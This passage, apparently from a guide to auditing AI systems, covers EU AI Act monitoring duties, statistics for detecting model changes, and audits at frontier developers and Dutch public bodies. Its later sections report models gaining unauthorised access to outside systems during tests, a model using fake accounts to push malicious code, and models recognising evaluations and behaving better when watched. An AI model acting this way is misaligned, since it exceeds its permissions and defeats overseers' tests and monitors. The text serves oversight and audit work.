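The vendor must run a post-market monitoring system to check whether its product still complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this involves collecting and analysing data on the performance of AI systems "throughout their lifetime". Where relevant, the vendor must also analyse how the product interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the employer has no general right to read it.

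The data "may be provided by deployers", and a vendor of recruitment software will need them to provide it. The vendor can see its software's scores, but only the employer knows whom the recruiters invited and how well the people they hired performed. If no customer shares this information, the vendor can monitor whether the scores are stable but not whether they are any good. An auditor can ask what the employer sent the vendor last year and what the vendor did with it.

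In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council dropped the plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment systems. Vendors' monitoring plans will probably differ considerably, which makes them harder to compare.

The employer's duty under Article 26(5) is to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", in the wording on the European Commission's page, and to inform the vendor where relevant. If the instructions tell customers to compare selection rates every quarter, the auditor can check whether anyone did. If they tell customers only to watch for unexpected results, the employer has to write its own criterion: which figures, how often, and at what point someone must act. (Banks and other financial institutions meet this duty by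 following the internal governance rules in financial law.)

Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection, meaning checks for changes in the incoming data, among their tests. The auditor confirms that a detection mechanism exists and evaluates how the system behaves when the data changes. The evaluation matters more, because a dashboard that has been green for two years may mean that the data hasn't changed or that the detector doesn't work. The auditor can find out by adding 300 applications from career changers to a copy of last year's data and running the detector on it.

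### The GPT-4 study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of a model changing while its name stayed the same. It compared the answers of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to the same questions. On one task, deciding whether each of 500 numbers was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that the model had become worse.

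Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without knowing any mathematics. When they tried composite numbers, they concluded that the March version tended to guess "prime" and the June version "composite". The test had measured a change in the model's habits, though many readers assumed its ability had changed.

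Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, so that each answer was correct for half of the questions. On the new set, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Some of the decline was therefore real for anyone who used the same question in both months, but a model that always gives the same answer would also score about 50%.

They also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Someone who copied the code by hand would hardly have noticed, but software that ran the reply automatically would have failed.

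Both results apply to the CV-screening system. If the auditor's test set contained only suitable applicants, a system that invited everyone would pass every test. If the vendor's software expects the language model to reply with a bare number, a newer and more capable model that replies with a sentence could cause missing or wrong scores.

### Detecting a substituted model

The 2023 study compared known model versions. More recent work examines whether an outsider can discover that a company is running a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways a company could substitute a model. It might run a quantized copy, which stores the parameters less precisely, answer only some requests with another model, or recognise well-known test questions and use the advertised model for those.

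One approach is to send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration they tried about 77% of the time. They also applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published model.

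The 11 companies weren't necessarily cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains why an honest company can fail this kind of test. Companies choose their own settings, usually without documenting them, including the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. An auditor who compares the service with a single reference copy may mistake a higher temperature for another model.

The auditor in *API-TAIL* sees only the returned texts but has a copy of the advertised model, and calculates how likely that model would have been to write each word. A text from another model will usually contain more words that are unlikely under the advertised model. A text written at a high temperature will too, so a sound test has to allow for every setting that an honest company might use. Detection becomes harder if the company substitutes another model for only a small share of requests,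 which still saves it some money.

All of this requires a trusted copy of the model. The CV-screening vendor rents its model from another company. If that company doesn't publish the parameters, neither the vendor nor the employer can run a trusted copy. They can still save the system's replies from January and compare later replies with them. This may show that something has changed since January, but it can't show that the January model was the one advertised.

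### How many CVs does it take to notice a decline?

A change in replies may be harmless, so the employer also needs to know whether accuracy has fallen. For that, recruiters have to label CVs with the right suggestion, as in the first test. If p₁ is the accuracy in the first period and p₂ the accuracy in the second, the number of labelled CVs needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

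The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real decline of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled CVs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% | 200 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 88% | 3,800 |
| 89% | 14,700 |

If two recruiters each spend two minutes on a CV, labelling 680 CVs takes about 45 hours of work, which an employer can manage once or twice a year. Detecting a fall of one point would take almost 1,000 hours for each period, so most employers will never be able to do it.

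Partial substitution is even harder to detect this way. Suppose the system is 90% accurate with its usual model and 85% accurate with a cheaper one. If the cheaper model handles 10% of applicants, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The auditor would need about 58,000 labelled CVs in each period to detect that drop.

The auditor can label fewer CVs by running both versions on the same set, because differences in difficulty between samples then no longer affect the comparison. Suppose the new version gets 7% of CVs wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 2%. The net fall is again five points, but about 280 CVs are enough to detect it. How many fewer CVs are needed depends on how often the versions disagree. This method misses any decline caused by new kinds of applicants, which the auditor can detect only with recent CVs.

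### What does an annual audit tell the board if the model changes monthly?

If the vendor updates its product every month and the auditor tests it each January, the finding covers about one-twelfth of the year's decisions, and the eleven later versions go untested. If each update had a one-in-ten chance of making the system noticeably worse, the chance of at least one such update before the next audit would be 69% (1 − 0.9¹¹). Nobody knows the true chance for a given product, but the board should not assume that a January finding still holds in December.

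Testing each version against the previous one can still miss a slow decline. Eleven monthly updates that each lowered accuracy by half a percentage point would take it from 90% to 84.5%, and no single comparison would probably reveal the decline. The auditor should compare each version with the January baseline.

Frequent testing adds false alarms, just as comparing many groups does. With eleven comparisons a year, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 43%. The auditor can bring the yearly risk down to 5% by setting a stricter threshold for each comparison, but this raises the number of CVs needed from 680 to about 1,200.

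Few employers will label that many CVs every month. Detecting that a system has changed takes far less work than measuring whether it has become worse, because it requires no labels. The auditor can rerun a fixed set of 300 CVs each month and compare only the scores. If the change in a single CV's score between runs has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average change across 300 CVs has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a one-point shift in the average would stand out. The employer can then ask recruiters to label CVs only in months when the scores have shifted.

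The audit report should state which product version, dates and kinds of applicant each test result covers, and the events after which nobody should rely on that result.

### "It is still the system that the vendor assessed"

Taken literally, management's last claim is almost certainly false, because vendors regularly fix bugs. The board needs to know whether anyone checked the changes. A better claim is that every change in 2028 to the model, the prompt or the scoring settings was either planned in the vendor's conformity assessment or reviewed in writing before release.

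Zhao and colleagues give a rule for deciding a similar claim, that a deployed AI agent is the one its operator documented. The record of each run has to identify the model, the versions of the tools it can use, and the version of each control around it, such as an approval step. All of these, not just the model name, must match the versions in force. The current draft of the American guidance they cite covers documentation of data sets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so model documentation may not mention the prompt or the approval step.

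For the CV-screening system, the auditor would want each log entry to contain the product version, the dated model version and a number identifying the prompt. An unlisted model version in March contradicts the claim unless the vendor can produce a review from before the switch. Matching entries are weaker evidence because the vendor's software writes them and can keep recording an old version number after an update. The model developer's invoices to the vendor may list the model version, which would make them a useful independent record if the vendor agrees to show them.

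The vendor's change log gives the reason for each update and the result of its review. The auditor can compare its dates with those in the employer's logs. A new version number without an entry in the change log needs an explanation.

The fixed test set can expose a change that nobody announced. Suppose the auditor runs the 300 CVs twice on the same day, and about six get a different suggestion the second time. If 24 then differ between the January and May runs, that is far more than ordinary variation would produce, so something in the product has changed, even if every version number is the same. If the results stay in the normal range, the system may still have changed how it treats other kinds of CV, since even 300 identical results could not rule out a change affecting about 1% of cases. The auditor should keep the set secret from the vendor, so that the vendor cannot adjust the product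 to it, and replace part of it each year as the applicants change.

Most of this evidence depends on the contract. The employer could ask for:

- 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the scoring, with notice afterwards for urgent security fixes
- a dated model version, never a general name
- access to the old and new versions together for a few weeks, so that the employer can run the same CVs through both
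- the vendor's written decision on whether each change is a substantial modification
- no experiments with unreleased versions on the employer's applicants

The vendor can promise to pass on a model's retirement date as soon as it learns that date, but not to keep the model for longer than its developer offers it.

If every log entry has a version number, the change log matches those numbers, each unplanned change has a review and the test set is stable, the auditor can support a claim about the changes that these records would reveal. The auditor still cannot determine whether the model's developer changed something on its own servers that had no visible effect on the results for the 300 CVs.

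### Should the auditor test all the time?

Continuous auditing replaces the yearly visit with frequent automatic checks, which suits a product that changes often. A script could compare version numbers each night, rerun the fixed CVs each month and calculate selection rates for men and women each quarter. The auditor would learn of a changed model within weeks and could test it before the next large recruitment round.

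The auditors risk taking over the control they are supposed to judge. Suppose their script finds a shift in scores, they email the head of recruitment, and recruitment pauses the product. After this happens twice, recruitment will probably stop checking for itself, because the auditors notice first. The script has then become the company's monitoring under Article 26(5), and nobody independent is checking whether it works. If the auditors then report that monitoring is effective, they are assessing their own work.

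It is better for recruitment or compliance to own the routine monitoring, including the thresholds and the decision to pause the system. The internal auditor can then test that monitoring, for example by slipping altered data into the monitoring tool and timing how long someone takes to respond, or by recalculating one month's figures from the original logs. If an alarm went off in June and nobody acted until September, the board should hear about the three-month delay even if the software worked correctly.

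Auditors can still keep a small test set of their own, which gives them evidence that management has not selected. This does no harm as long as management does not rely on the test set. But a shared script is often cheaper, and in a small company the auditor may be the only person able to write one. The auditor can then write it, hand it over to compliance with the instructions, and leave audits of it to someone else for the first 12 months.

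## What can be verified inside a company that builds general-purpose models?

Some questions about the CV-screening system went unanswered because the language model's developer held the evidence. Neither the employer nor the vendor could inspect the training data or find out whether the developer had changed something on its servers. The developer's internal auditors may be able to read its records, question its engineers and test the model directly.

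This access is enough to verify some claims. The developer's auditor can find out which version of the model answered the vendor's requests in March, if the company recorded each deployment. But the auditor would struggle to say whether the training data suited a recruitment product. The developer did not build the model for recruitment, so probably nobody there decided what "suitable" would mean. The bigger question for the company's board is whether the model could cause harm on a very large scale.

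### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses, and document the results
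- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that run it with adequate cybersecurity

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can check compliance through its own evaluations. An internal auditor can confirm from records that a test took place or that a report went out. The duty to reduce systemic risks is much harder to audit, because Article 55 does not specify how low those risks must be.

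Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8, a developer that signs the Code must make someone responsible for giving the board, or a similar body, assurance about how the company manages systemic risk. The Code mentions an internal audit function as one possible provider but does not require one. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the Code lets companies decide who provides the assurance and how to organise the work.

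### How could internal audit work at a developer?

Gomez and colleagues compare the options for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. They draw on auditing standards and AI governance research and do not study a working audit department. They find little evidence that existing assurance covers these companies' governance and controls as a whole.

**Scope.** An audit can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions.

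| Level | What the auditor examines | How quickly findings go out of date | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and filters that block harmful outputs | Quickly | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who approves a release, and what the board knows | Slowest | Safeguards that don't work |

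Governance audits are the cheapest and need the least technical skill, so a small department will be tempted to do no other kind. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, an American credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents but had not fixed known vulnerabilities.

Auditors employed by the company can work with sensitive material without sending it anywhere. However, outsiders may feel that the company is assessing its own work, and the few people with the right skills often come from the teams under audit. An engineer who designed last year's safety tests will understand this year's results better than most auditors, but shouldn't judge them so soon. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also sell consultancy to the company, and it can audit only what the company is willing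 to share.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a head of internal audit employed by the company brings in outside specialists. This is probably the best of the three options, but to protect secrets, it would let the specialists rely on checklists and on answers that somebody inside the company has validated. They would then add expertise but not much independence, because the company would still choose what they see.

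Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine roughly one release in three. They recommend keeping annual audits for governance and other things that change slowly. After an incident or an unexpected jump in capability, a rapid review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

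Auditors could assess the company over a period instead of assessing each release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that the four companies used internally during one month. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing companies periodically. This makes sense because staff often use a model for months before customers do.

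Auditors' access can range from policies and organisation charts, through control designs and internal reports, to interviews, incident records, logs and code. Auditors cannot confirm that a control works from policies and designs alone, but more access creates more opportunities for leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest time limits on access, different levels of access for different auditors, and "clean rooms" where auditors can study material under controlled conditions.

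### How much assurance can an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues base their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on how much an outside auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, in the best existing audits |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Also how well the company manages risk overall | A near-term goal for leading developers |
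| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust, across all relevant systems and processes | More about the whole company, but not that it is free of significant deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough that the conclusion does not depend on the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | No |

The non-public information can include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and want each finding to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. Several contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for them. To their credit, though, they describe half of their own scale as out of reach.

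An internal auditor may see more than AAL-2 calls for and still not provide AAL-2 assurance, because the levels also require independence from the company. Independence matters most if the chief executive and the board want to mislead regulators.

### What documents, interviews and systems each contribute

Some developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices with employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides what these evaluators can use into documents, staff and infrastructure. Internal auditors draw on the same sources.

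Suppose a developer's policy requires software to monitor all work by its internal AI agents and a person to review every alert within a day. The auditor can use documents such as the alert log to calculate how long the reviews took. An interview may reveal that reviewers close most weekend alerts unread on Monday morning, or that one research team has its own unmonitored servers. To find out whether the software raises an alert when it should, the auditor needs access to the system itself.

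In the first assessment of this kind, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. System access mattered because Anthropic could not have listed these vulnerabilities in any document. That summer, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

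Even a company that owns all the records may not know which ones to look at. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

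The second search is much better evidence than the first, but an auditor would still have reservations. The first stage excluded 98% of the transcripts from closer review, and a model from the same family as those under investigation reviewed the rest. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would also find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The auditor could better estimate the share of incidents the search catches by adding a few hundred realistic made-up incidents to the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

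### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative public case so far concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

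Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, which need different kinds of evidence. Four of them show the range:

| Claim | Records | Tests | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | Results for earlier models | Capability tests | Whether the models did their best in the tests |
| Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, across all situations, is very unlikely | How the company trained the models, and experience with earlier ones | Alignment tests, which look for harmful behaviour | How far good behaviour in the past predicts the future |
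| Safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment considered most likely | Settings and logs of the monitoring | Tests of the monitors | Whether they would catch something new |
| The analysis covers the important threats | Lists of threats | None | Almost everything |

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review might catch mistakes, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence about Claude.

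In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

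It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject most of the case for it. The reason is that a catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is able to cause it, a model that is inclined to, and safeguards that fail. Put as probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(inclined, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and inclined)

If tests show that the model has at most a 1% chance of being capable, the product is at most 1%, even if the evidence about the other two factors is worthless. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable, the company must show that the other two factors multiply to at most 2% to keep the product at or below 1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an argument from limited capability stops working as models improve. The company then has to rely on the parts of its case that METR found weak.

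Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the conclusions followed from the stated evidence, but not whether the underlying records were accurate. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, which led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

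Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Readers still can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review to appear. The board's own auditor is worth having under terms like these because the board should receive the findings whether or not the company publishes them.

#### Errors that an internal auditor could have caught

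METR had earlier reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on whether its models could automate research. The models had reached the top of the scale on most of the tests, so the tests could no longer measure how capable they were. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in the original report. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

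An internal auditor with the survey file could have found the miscounted answer in minutes. The small sample is the more serious problem. Even if the 16 people were a random sample and had all answered "no", up to 17% of the staff might have answered "yes" (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Checking a published statement against its internal version is also straightforward. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The estimate is so close to two, and so uncertain, that the claim of a speed-up below two cannot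 be confirmed or ruled out. An auditor who compared the two versions could have told the board that the public one omitted this uncertainty.

#### Does more access settle the question?

According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in October Anthropic began giving six staff at METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic has no right to veto their risk analysis.

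METR used extensive private data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations, who could see it, remained very uncertain about what it meant.

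The access did help in one respect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

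### When a model recognises a test

Recent models often recognise that they are being evaluated, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, so its behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test scenarios and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful behaviour in such situations is 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests, and behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the auditor can't derive an upper bound from the results.

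The model may behave equally well whether or not it detects signs of a test, in which case the original bound holds. But a model that behaves worse when it detects no such signs could produce the same clean result, and running more tests of the same kind does not distinguish between the two.

The UK institute and Anthropic both found that one model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved more aggressively in tests than the others. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. In a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR's main disagreement with the company was also about evaluation awareness, which METR (2026) thought might weaken the alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists evaluation awareness as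 a limitation.

Records of real use avoid part of the problem, as they do for the employer. A developer's auditor can examine a random sample of the work that internal agents did last month. But the sample will probably miss behaviour that appears only in the rare, high-stakes situations that developers built the tests to imitate.

### "The risk from our models is low"

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because AI companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can no more check the claim "the risk from our models is low" than "our agent is safe", because it gives no level of risk or time period.

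A developer's internal auditor can ask management to make narrower claims alongside a broader one. For example, management might claim that every new model in 2027 completed the evaluations in the company's safety framework before staff started using it for their work. The auditor would check this by comparing the evaluation dates with the dates staff began using each model, taken from the infrastructure team's server records.

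Another might be that the monitoring software detects at least 90% of a set of harmful actions written by people outside the monitoring team. The auditor can test this in the same way as whether the recruiters catch planted errors.

The broader claim about risk would remain impossible to settle, but the auditor can still examine how the company reached its judgement by reading the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the papers that went to the board. Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with a separate review by two of its own researchers and another by METR. If reviewers like these thought the evidence was inadequate, the auditor can check whether the board heard their objections before it approved the next model.

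## What have audits of real algorithms been able to conclude?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, so no auditor can yet report on a year of compliance with them. The closest evidence comes from audits under other rules. Public auditors in the Netherlands examine government algorithms, New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the EU makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year.

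### Nine algorithms of the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how central government spends money and runs its operations, and reports to parliament. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed nine algorithms at nine public bodies and found that three met the court's basic requirements and six did not.

The Court chose algorithms that strongly affect people or businesses and that it thought were most likely to be misused, so we cannot conclude that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fall short. Seven of the nine were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply the rules for a benefit. The other two were an image recogniser and a system that learns from past crime data.

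The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) (the Court under its Dutch name), explains the method:

1. The organisation explained how it limited each risk in the Court's audit framework, which covers governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management. It supplied documents as support.
2. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using the documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews.
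3. They rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it.
4. The organisation commented and could send more documents before the Court settled its ratings.
5. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important element.

| Algorithm | Result | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Met the requirements | |
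| Matching traffic fines to addresses | Met the requirements | |
| Signals for checking welfare payments | Met the requirements | |
| Covid support for businesses | Fell short | IT management |
| Housing benefit | Fell short | IT management |
| State pension applications | Fell short | IT management |
| Crime forecasting (police) | Fell short | No bias check, no privacy assessment, IT management |
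| Searching for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Fell short | Outsourcing agreements, IT management |
| Quality of passport photos | Fell short | Outsourcing agreements, no privacy assessment, no view of how it works |

Under the Court's strict pass rule, an organisation fails if it falls short on any of the twelve elements in the summary chart. If it had an independent 5% chance of falling short on each, it would fail 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The reasons for the six failures are therefore more informative than their number. Three of the six organisations failed mainly because they could not show who had access to the algorithm and its data, a weakness the Court had reported in government IT for years.

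#### What the auditors could not establish

Most of the organisations did not check for bias. This was enough to contradict any claim that they controlled it, but not to show that the results were biased. The Court therefore wrote that it could not rule out undesirable bias in some of the algorithms.

The Court also found that organisations did not always compare an algorithm's input with its output to check that nobody was missing. Many took the absence of error messages as proof that everything had worked. For the Covid support scheme, nobody had analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so the Court could not tell whether the algorithm led to the right decisions.

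The passport-photo algorithm is the most similar to the CV-screening system, because an outside supplier developed and managed it. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, which the Court called a black box. The agency that used the algorithm did not know which features of a photo it used, so the agency could not check whether the software still worked properly or whether it rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often.

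Opacity was rarely the problem for the auditors, though. They could inspect the models in most cases, and the organisations could explain in outline how the models worked. The gaps came mainly from weak contracts and checks that nobody had made. An auditor can't assume that a language model can be inspected or explained in the same way, but should still look for weak contracts and missing checks first.

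A pass is also limited evidence. The Court's description of its method does not mention running test cases through the algorithms. The driving-fitness system passed because the organisation had adequate controls, so its pass does not show how often it misjudges drivers.

### Well controlled, but does it work?

The Court has continued this work on other algorithms. In May 2026, it published an assessment of iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to analyse data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. When a car matches a profile of suspicious behaviour, officers get a "hit" and decide whether to act on it.

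The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) covers 48 risks of iTrechter and concludes that the police control most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment, the same omission the Rekenkamer had found in their crime-forecasting system four years earlier. They also could not properly demonstrate that all the IT systems behind iTrechter were secure.

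The motorway patrol team that the Court examined did not record what its hits led to, so no one can establish how many hits officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. The controls might all work and the software might still direct officers to the wrong cars.

The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BHO* found a similar gap at Customs, which uses hundreds of profiles to select shipments of military goods, and of civilian goods with military uses, for inspection. In 2024, Customs carried out 500 more checks than it had agreed with the foreign ministry, but it could not show how effective the profiles were. Some of the profiles examined had one hit or none that year. Another was set up wrongly, and that error produced all but one of its hits. When Customs evaluated its profiles, it counted hits and checks but did not consider what the inspectors found in the containers.

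An employer can easily make this mistake. A dashboard that shows 10,000 screened CVs, each with a review, measures how much work was done. To learn whether the system works well, the employer has to record what happened afterwards.

Outside auditors will not fill such gaps for everyone. The Netherlands Court of Audit examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 public bodies reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these, and only 5% appeared in the public register. The Court does not need to examine them all, since many were experiments and it selects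 by risk, but most systems will only ever have an internal auditor.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Two outside reviews of the model show what technical access adds.

The city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published the first audit in 2021. *Gekleurde technologie* describes "a chance" (in translation) that the model would produce biased results, for instance because it used low literacy, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The office also found too few safeguards and no way to trace how the city had made its ethical choices. These findings concern the model's inputs and the organisation around it. The office's summary gives no measured difference between groups.

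The second came from Lighthouse Reports, an organisation of investigative journalists, which obtained the source code and the trained model after almost two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it in a web file, and the journalists found that the file's code contained the real records, without names.

They could then run the model themselves, and they tested the effect of each of its 315 inputs. For gender, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared each person's two scores. The model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents and people with money problems, among others, and some of its language variables seemed to act as a proxy for ethnicity.

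The two reviews point in the same direction, but the first identified a possible bias, while the second measured how the scores changed. In the second review, the journalists couldn't tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because they had no data on its accuracy for each group. The training data also didn't represent all of Rotterdam's welfare recipients.

An expert they consulted described the model's overall accuracy as "essentially random guessing", but the city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks found a breach in 10 cases out of 100, the model would find about 15, and the other 85 people would still face an investigation that found nothing.

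The most useful detail for an auditor is a script in the city's code. It tested whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. The staff handbook did not mention it, and Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. A reviewer with a checklist could have found the script and recorded that a bias test existed. (The city said that it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove.)

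Nissewaard, a smaller Dutch municipality, bought its welfare-fraud software from the company Totta Data Lab. According to a government answer to parliamentary questions, published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the research institute TNO found that the software gave different results for the same input and that it was hard to check whether the company had met its legal and procedural requirements. The municipality stopped using the software because of both findings.

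A warning about an algorithm can remain a difference of opinion for years if nobody measures the effect. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, could lead to ethnic profiling because it used postcodes. The response was that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. Both statements can be true, and neither shows how large any profiling effect was.

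### New York's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the nearest precedent for the CV-screening system. Employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

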